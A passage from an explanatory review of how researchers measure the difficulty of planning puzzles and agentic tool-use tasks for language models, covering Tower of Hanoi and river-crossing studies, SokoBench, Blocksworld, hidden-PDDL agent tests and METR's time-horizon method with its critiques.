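A model that writes out the moves itself has a much longer task. The last column below shows how often it would finish without a mistake if it got 0.5% of moves wrong.

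| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that solutions to the largest Hanoi puzzles could not fit in the models' output. This is right for 13 disks or more, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves those sizes out. But accuracy collapsed at around eight or nine disks, where the solution needs only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

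The models also made illegal moves, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. So larger puzzles seem to increase the models' error rate per move as well as the number of moves required.

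The point of collapse also depends on how a model picks each token, which it normally does partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues turned off this randomness for DeepSeek-R1, its success rate fell from 18% to zero on eight-disk puzzles and from 44% to about zero in Blocks World with four blocks.

### Executing a procedure and searching for one

Lawsen's more important objection is that a long plan can require little search, as with the binary counter described earlier. To test whether models could produce the Hanoi procedure, Lawsen asked several for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was small, and the models may have reproduced a memorized program, since it appears in many textbooks.

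Shojaee and colleagues tried the reverse, giving models the Hanoi procedure and asking them to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The two results are compatible because these models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't reliably follow the procedure for hundreds of steps. This weakness matters in an agent, but it isn't a failure to find a plan.

They also gave models a procedure for Checker Jumping, again with little benefit. That procedure was a backtracking search, which tries each legal move and undoes moves when it reaches a dead end. A model following it still has to do all the searching, so this experiment does not test execution separately from search.

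Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether shorter answers would help. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the first half of 2025, for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. Success still dropped sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

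Output length is therefore not the main problem. However, resuming partway through a solution may add another difficulty, because the model has to work out where it is in the procedure.

### River crossings with no solution

Apple's original River Crossing tests used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. Puzzles with six or more pairs are impossible with a boat this small. The revised paper removes these cases and notes that the models had already failed with three pairs.

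Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The size of the boat explains this. Two complete pairs fit in a four-person boat, so one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. No actor is separated from their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. In a three-person boat, the solver has to separate actors from their agents and keep checking that both banks are safe. Five pairs can cross in only 11 crossings, but no routine as simple as the ferrying one produces that solution.

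A plan 18 times as long was therefore easier to find. If the researchers had reported only the number of pairs, difficulty would have appeared to rise and then fall for no reason.

### One box in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) removes almost all search from Sokoban. Each puzzle is a straight corridor containing a worker, a box and a marked square. The worker only has to keep walking towards the square, pushing the box along. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and each appears in four orientations.

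They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b (the last two from August 2025), with eight attempts per map. Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on long corridors.

Structural measures other than plan length don't change in this test. If each fact gives the worker's square, the width is 1 for every corridor, because reaching each new square makes a new fact true. The correlation complexity is also 1, since a score that rewards the worker for moving along the corridor always leads to the goal.

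Monti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to counting. The models received each map as rows of characters and had to count its squares. Each extra square is another chance to lose count. Counting errors don't explain everything, since GPT-5-mini did unusually well at a length of about 50.

A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini wrote the task in PDDL, and a conventional planner then searched for a solution. This helped only modestly, even though the PDDL had syntax errors in just seven runs. In most of the failures, the planner found a correct plan for a corridor of the wrong length. The model also did worse on vertical corridors, where each square is on a separate line.

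These failures may be weak evidence of how models perform on Sokoban tasks written in PDDL, where every square has a name and models don't need to count anything. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, models wrote correct PDDL for 100 blocks when each fact came from a sentence in the description.

### Nine puzzles and six models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, all from 2025, on a wider range of puzzles. Each of the nine puzzles had five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Averaged over all the models and puzzles, the success rate fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4.

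They expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and one that relies on familiar patterns to fail abruptly. The Hanoi table above shows why this test is unreliable. A model with a small, constant error rate per move would also fail abruptly, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

The results show how little a puzzle's complexity class predicts whether a model will solve it. Boolean satisfiability, the general form of 3SAT, is NP-complete. GPT-5 Pro passed it at every level up to 6 but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. In the Water Jug puzzle, the agent measures an exact amount of water using two jugs. It can do this with a simple routine of repeatedly filling one jug, pouring it into the other, and emptying the second jug whenever it is full, yet every model failed at level 5.

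However, the levels are not comparable between puzzles, because Utsho and colleagues chose them by judgement. Some puzzles also test something other than what their names suggest. For Rubik's Cube, the input included the sequence of turns that scrambled the cube, so a model could solve it by reversing the sequence and inverting each turn. This may be why all six models passed the first three levels and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6.

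### Taller towers, more towers and more goals

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) used Blocksworld to vary the shape of the task. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) to dig target blocks out of towers and, in most tasks, stack them in a given order. They checked whether each plan was valid and whether it was as short as possible.

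| What increases | Valid plans | Shortest possible | Hardest solved task: length of shortest plan | Blocks in that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of 12 towers, with one target | 13 of 48 | 13 | 619 | about 3,700 |
| Number of towers, with one target in each | 14 of 43 | 9 | 766 | about 700 |
| Height, towers and targets together | 16 of 33 | 16 | 536 | about 1,600 |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 18 of 50 | 5 | 860 | about 500 |

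Success rates cannot be compared across rows because they depend on how large the researchers made the tasks. The last two columns are more informative. The hardest solved tasks differ by a factor of seven in number of blocks, but by a factor of less than two in plan length. For this model and domain, plan length seems to describe the limit better than the amount of text. The model also used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, whichever feature increased, as if it were working through the plan one step at a time.

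The design doesn't fully separate the parameters, since no set of tasks increased the number of towers alone. It does show the effect of making goals interact. With one target per tower, the model can clear each target by moving the blocks above it to the table, and then build the new tower. If *d* is the number of blocks above a target and there are *g* targets, the shortest plan has

2 × (the sum of all the *d*) + 2(*g* − 1) actions.

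When a tower contains two targets, a shortest plan must sometimes move one target straight to its final position while clearing the blocks above the other. Gemini 3 Pro usually missed this shortcut, and most of its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard in general, but these tasks avoid the deadlocks that make it hard. A simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan in all four sets. The experiment therefore shows that the model can follow an efficient routine for hundreds of actions, but not that it can solve the hard cases of optimal planning.

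Bohnet and colleagues also emphasise that Gemini beat the planner LAMA, which solved only two of the tall-tower tasks. But LAMA had just 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, and a program written for Blocksworld would solve all of these tasks almost instantly. LAMA did better on some small tasks. With eight or ten towers and two targets in each, it found the shortest plan, while Gemini's plan had 26 extra actions.

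The researchers rewrote the tasks as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking, to test whether familiar words helped. Gemini 3 Pro solved 14 of the tall-tower tasks in this form and 13 in the original. When all the parameters increased together, it solved 14 in the abstract form and 16 in the original. It often solved different tasks in the two versions, so a single failure is weak evidence that a task is beyond the model.

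### Puzzles chosen for their complexity class

Some benchmark designers choose problems because theorists have proved them hard. *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* (Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan, 2025) proposes Countdown, an arithmetic game that is NP-complete. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each at most once. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 10 make 24 in three steps: 10 + 5 = 15, 15 − 7 = 8, and 8 × 3 = 24.

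Countdown is almost the opposite of the Tower of Hanoi. With *n* numbers, no plan has more than *n* − 1 steps, because each step replaces two numbers with one. But six numbers allow about 21 million sequences of five steps, and ten numbers allow about 26 quadrillion sequences of nine. A solution is trivial to carry out, so failures are much more likely to come from the search than from the execution.

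NPHardEval, a 2024 benchmark of nine tasks, takes complexity classes into account. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generated new problems for 44 tasks and tested 101 models. It divided the tasks into easy, medium and hard suites and labelled the hard suite NP-complete. On the hard suite, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%, while two open-weight models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 33% and 27%.

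Srivastava and colleagues report that performance drops sharply as problems go from polynomial to exponential complexity. But the hard suite doesn't isolate this change. It includes the Tower of Hanoi, which needs no search, and matrix chain multiplication, which a standard method solves in polynomial time. Its satisfiability problems have at most eight variables, so NP-completeness has no practical effect, and a careful model could check all the combinations, of which there are at most 256.

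Without tools, overall accuracy on the benchmark fell by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano. A model that can run code can use a program for both long execution and small searches, so these puzzles are a poor guide to what an agent with a computer can do.

### Which parameters predicted failure

Plan length predicted failure fairly well when the rules and the type of solution stayed the same, as with Hanoi disks, corridors and block towers, where each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. It did not predict failure when the type of solution changed, such as between three-person and four-person boats, or across different puzzles. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved Hanoi puzzles of roughly 100 moves more than half the time but had trouble with a corridor of 30 squares.

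*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) proposes that three properties of a puzzle together limit what a model can learn about it: how quickly the solution grows, how many actions are available, and how local each move's effect is. The river crossings suggest adding a fourth property, whether a repeated routine solves the puzzle, and the corridors suggest a fifth, how hard it is to read the state from the text.

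There is little evidence that complexity class improved these predictions. It isn't usefully defined for the hardest river crossings, because complexity classes describe infinite families of puzzles and only a few puzzles with a three-person boat are solvable. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare an NP-hard family with an easy one while matching plan length, text length and the number of available actions, at sizes where exhaustive search is impractical.

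The sizes at which models failed are also out of date, because the newest models in these studies are from late 2025. Models from later in 2026 did far better on the visual puzzles described earlier, so the current limits are probably higher. Higher overall scores don't show whether the same features still make a puzzle hard for the newer models.

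## Measuring the difficulty of work that agents do with tools

Everyday work rarely comes with a list of states and actions. Someone who asks an agent why a report shows the wrong total doesn't say which files exist, what each command does or exactly what counts as success. Nobody can calculate the plan length or width of such a job until someone writes these things down.

### A formal model behind an ordinary description

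An evaluator can write a formal model of the task and hide it from the agent. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, a study from October 2026, gives models tasks in plain English, while a hidden PDDL description determines which actions are possible and whether the goal is met. The evaluator therefore knows whether a plan exists and, if so, what the shortest one is.

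The 50 tasks come from five domains. Three are Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics. The other two are new. In one, the agent assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity, and in the other it finds suitable beds for hospital patients. Ten tasks have no solution, for example because the destination city has no truck. The shortest plans for the other 40 range from 2 to 63 actions.

The researchers tested four older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, none of which was trained to reason at length before answering. Each model attempted every task nine times. In six attempts it wrote out a whole plan, using a different prompting method each time. In the other three it acted as an agent, using tools to inspect the current state or change it. An action whose preconditions did not hold ended the attempt. The models made 1,800 attempts in total.

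| | Writing a whole plan | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the 40 solvable tasks | 31 (77.5%) | 16 (40%) |
| Model and method | GPT-4o, reasoning before it plans | GPT-4o, reasoning before each tool call |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised, all models | 22 of 240 attempts | 10 of 120 attempts |
| Average cost per attempt | $0.007 | $0.031 |

All four models did worse when acting, and the gap appeared in all five domains.

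### Why acting need not be harder

The tasks themselves can't explain this gap. The study includes a proof that, in this setting, acting is never harder than planning ahead. Given any method that writes whole plans, an agent can copy it:

1. Make four calls, which return an overview of the task, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state.
2. Reconstruct the task description from the answers, and run the planning method on it.
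3. Take the actions in the resulting plan, one call at a time.
4. Make a final call to say that the goal holds. If the method found that no plan exists, report that instead of taking any actions.

Actions are deterministic and nothing else changes the state, so a valid plan also works when the agent carries it out. The copy needs five more calls than the plan has actions. The agent's budget is three calls for every action in a shortest plan, with a minimum of 20 calls. For example, if the shortest plan has ten actions, the budget is 30 calls and the copy needs 15. Every successful plan in the experiment would have fitted within the budget.

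The agents could therefore have planned first and done at least as well as the same models writing whole plans, but they did worse. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. The lack of checking doesn't explain the gap, because the models writing whole plans couldn't check the state either. The researchers think the likelier cause is that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan.

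A task has the same shortest plan, width and complexity class in both settings, so none of these measures could have predicted that GPT-4o's success rate would fall by about half.

Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, did not help. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. The critic also rejected so many proposals that 15% of attempts ran out of calls.

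This test is stricter than most software, where a command that can't run usually returns an error message and the agent can try something else. The comparison is fair because whole plans with an impossible action also failed, but the rule removes one of the main advantages of acting. Newer models may also plan before they act without any prompting.

In 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, the models correctly answered that no plan existed only 32 times (8.9%). Of the 22 correct answers from models writing whole plans, 13 were for a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly answered only once that no plan existed. The models seem to treat every task as solvable.

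### The shape of the tool calls

Writing a full PDDL model takes a lot of work, and many jobs mainly involve looking things up. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes such jobs with a graph of the correct tool calls. An arrow joins two calls if one needs the other's result. The graph's depth is the number of calls in the longest chain, and its breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth.

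One example is the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One call looks up Google. Two more look up Instagram and then its parent company, and a fourth compares the companies. The longest chain has three calls, so the depth is 3 and the breadth is 4/3.

Multiplying depth by breadth gives the number of calls, which is just the length of the plan. If an agent gets 5% of calls wrong, independently of one another, it has a 54% chance of completing 12 calls without a mistake, whether the graph has depth 12 and breadth 1 or depth 3 and breadth 4. Depth adds information only if mistakes do more damage in long chains, as Otani and colleagues expect.

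Otani and colleagues tested four models on about 3,000 questions. Some agents chose one tool call at a time, while others wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a call failed. The two methods were about equally accurate across the range of graph depths and breadths, but planning everything first used a third to a half as many tokens. For well-defined questions like these, a deep graph is therefore no reason to plan one step at a time. They accept that planning step by step may be better when the agent has to explore.

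The graph also leaves out what the agent must know about the tools. A request for "employees" fails if the database uses the name "employee_counts" and accepts only exact matches. Otani and colleagues treat this as a separate property, tool robustness, and vary it by turning approximate matching on or off. The same graph of calls can therefore be easy with one database and hard with another.

Depth and breadth describe a correct solution, so someone has to know one before measuring them. Otani and colleagues mostly took their solutions from the datasets' reference answers, which an evaluator wouldn't have for a new job. The measures also ignore the wrong options available to the agent. One of their toolsets has 27 tools and another has 7, but a graph of the same shape has the same depth and breadth with either.

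### Difficulty levels from a generator

Benchmark designers can also control difficulty when they create tasks. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 kinds of task set on grids, each with four levels from "easy" to "expert". In one, the agent has to find a gold key, open a gold door, find a red key behind it and open a red door to reach the goal. A program generates new layouts for each level.

Higher levels have larger grids, more objects, more complex constraints and longer episodes. Because these all increase together, as in the puzzles described earlier, a failure at the expert level doesn't show which of them caused it. The expert level may also be harder in one task than in another.

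The benchmark's scoring makes results more comparable. It places each agent between random play and a solver program written for the task:

score = (agent's reward − random play's reward) / (solver's reward − random play's reward)

If random play earns 2 points, the solver earns 10 and the agent earns 6, the agent's score is 0.5. The score measures how well the agent did, but not how hard it is to find a good policy, since the solver's programmer had already done that work.

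Which tasks were hardest depended on the agent. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, had the best overall score, 0.447, after training on 250,000 examples from the solvers. It led in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini, with no training on the benchmark, scored 0.309 overall but led in generalisation. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO led in tasks with several agents.

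Difficulty also depends on how a model receives and handles the task. Language models consistently did better when given the grid as rows of characters than as a description in sentences. Prompting them to reason before each action raised scores by a factor of 3 to 10. Neither change affects the rules or the layout, so a generator's level can't fully measure a task's difficulty.

### How METR fits a time horizon

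All these measures require someone to know the rules or a correct solution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed summarising an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

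METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates this:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
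3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the length of the task and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, the odds of success double each time the length halves. An agent with a two-hour horizon then has a 20% chance of success on an eight-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

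The horizon doesn't say how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The curve also doesn't show the large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If difficulty depended only on human time, GPT-5 would have succeeded at each of these tasks about half the time.

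### From two hours to a working week

Horizons have grown quickly. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR staff member, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The staff member had expected the best model to reach only about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, twice as many as before. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

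*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a November update in which METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

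The models did much less well on the tasks in the update that need judgement. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't imply a week-long horizon on research.

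### How far to trust the human times

Human completion times are uncertain, partly because METR leaves failed attempts out of its average. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in eight, and a third gives up after ten. The average is the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is four hours, and the third attempt doesn't affect it.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this and other uncertainties included. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested bias is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter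 than they should and could affect the doubling time too.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose about as steadily as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

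METR's professionals also start each task with little background, like a new employee, so someone who knows the project might need far less time. The tasks are cleaner than most real work because a program has to be able to score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to the conversion alone, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude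 between kinds of work.

### Measures that include spending

An agent's success also depends on the resources it is allowed to use. In a July 2026 note on alternatives to the time horizon, METR quotes a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute that, without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The note defines a range of measures using two curves, one for an agent and one for a person, that show the score each reaches with a given amount of money or time.

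As an illustration, suppose the job is to make a program faster. A person gains one point for every $10 spent. An agent that has spent *x* dollars has 2√*x* points, so it makes fast progress at first and then slows down. The measures give these results:

| Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Agent's score for a fixed amount of spending | 20 points for $100 |
| Agent's score once more spending stops helping | none, because the score never levels off |
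| Agent's spending to reach a fixed score | $225 for 30 points |
| Returns to spending | doubling the spending raises the score by 41% |
| Score adjusted for cost, if a point is worth $10 | 10 points |
| Pass or fail against a person with the same budget | pass at $300, fail at $500 |
| Human spending that matches the agent's score | $200, when the agent has spent $100 |
| Largest budget at which the agent still matches a person (the expenditure horizon) | $400 |
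| Largest saving from using the agent instead of a person | $100 |
| Human cost divided by agent cost for a fixed score | 4 at 10 points, 2 at 20 points |

METR's usual time horizon combines many pass-or-fail results like those in the sixth row. This discards information, because an agent that narrowly misses the target counts the same as one that achieves nothing. Matching the agent's score to a point on the human curve uses the results more efficiently, but it requires measuring the whole curve instead of one point.

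Several of these measures fail if the agent beats people at every level of spending. The expenditure horizon, for example, has no finite value because people never catch up. The ratio in the last row still works.

For tasks with a yes-or-no result, the note describes the cost of a pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs $8 on average. This assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer.

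Of these measures, only the human curve describes the task without reference to the agent under test. METR points out that if an agent's human-equivalent time were stable across tasks, an evaluator could predict its performance on a new task without running the agent on it. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours show that human-equivalent time isn't stable enough to predict whether an agent will succeed at a particular task.

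### Which features predict failure?

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critique of METR's approach, argues that the time a task takes is a poor description of its difficulty. Copying a long table by hand can take days without being hard, while finding the flaw in a short proof can be very hard even if it takes an expert only minutes. Researchers have therefore looked for other features of tasks that might explain why agents fail.

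METR labelled every task in its original paper on 16 "messiness" factors. It chose factors that might distinguish real work from its test tasks and might affect how well agents perform.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, investigated why AI agents are much better at some tasks than at others. One hypothesis is that they do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The post had GPT-5.4 grade tasks on various features from inside METR's task environments, then compared the grades with how hard the tasks were for AI systems. Simple, measurable properties described the pattern poorly. This may mean that the important features are hard to define, or that GPT-5.4 graded them badly.

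*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that no single feature is likely to be enough. It proposes that features used in forecasting should be measurable and interpretable, show a stable trend over time, and together be sufficient to explain difficulty. Human time probably isn't sufficient, and it is getting harder to measure as tasks become longer. The post recommends tracking several features at once, and highlights the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to complete a task. That cost may be easier to measure, because people can use AI to finish tasks that would take them weeks alone. But it should fall as AI improves, so evaluators would have to keep measuring it, unlike the length of a shortest plan, which doesn't change.

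Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) developed a more systematic set of features in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for the most. For each kind of demand, an AI system's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like a horizon. Researchers can then predict the system's success on a new question from the question's ratings.

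Unlike plan length or human time, these ratings distinguish a question that is hard because it needs obscure knowledge from one that is hard because it needs long reasoning. An agent with a search engine might find only the second kind difficult. However, Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to benchmark questions rather than to long jobs with tools, where the demands may only become clear partway through. A language model may also underrate a demand that it fails to detect, and other models may miss the same demand when they attempt the task.

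### Timing people or modelling the job

Suppose a company's nightly backup stops working because someone renamed a folder. An engineer who knows the system fixes it in ten minutes, while a new employee needs three hours. In a formal model, the shortest plan might have two actions, correcting the folder's name in a settings file and rerunning the backup.

The formal plan is short because the model's author already knew the cause. The evaluator could include other possible causes and hide which one is true, making the problem partially observable. But someone would still have to list the causes, and thinking of the right one may be the hardest part of the job. A model also needs an exact goal, so before calculating anything, its author has to settle questions that the agent might have to work out, such as whether the company wants to keep its old backups.

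Human time includes all of this, and it works for any job that a person can do and someone can judge. It can cover work with no exact definition of success, such as designing an evaluation. But it gives the same value to eight hours of routine editing and eight hours of searching for an unlikely bug. It also depends on the tools people have. Flipping 30 switches through the binary counter's full sequence would take about 34 years by hand at one flip per second, but someone who can write a program to do it would need only minutes. Some tasks that are trivial for people are also hard for AI. Anyone can see how to push a box along a straight corridor, yet models from 2025 failed when the corridor was long.

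Timing people also becomes expensive as tasks get longer. Having three people attempt each of METR's 31 longest tasks would take at least 744 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed. The hidden-PDDL study needed only a breadth-first search to calculate the shortest plans, although someone first had to write the PDDL models.

An evaluator can also use a formal model to prove that a task is impossible. If every person who tries a task fails, the evaluator can't tell from those failures whether it is unsolvable or just very hard. Without the hidden models, no one could have been certain that ten of the study's tasks were unsolvable, and the agents' failure to recognise this would have been much harder to detect.

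Any task with a complete formal model is easy to check, and agents seem to do especially well on work that a program can check. Planning benchmarks may therefore overstate how well agents would do on other tasks that need equally long plans.

Few studies have compared human time with formal measures on the same tasks. The hidden-PDDL study reports no human times, and METR's tasks have no published widths or shortest plans. Timing people on the hidden-PDDL study's 40 solvable tasks could easily show whether the formal measures predict any failures that human time does not.
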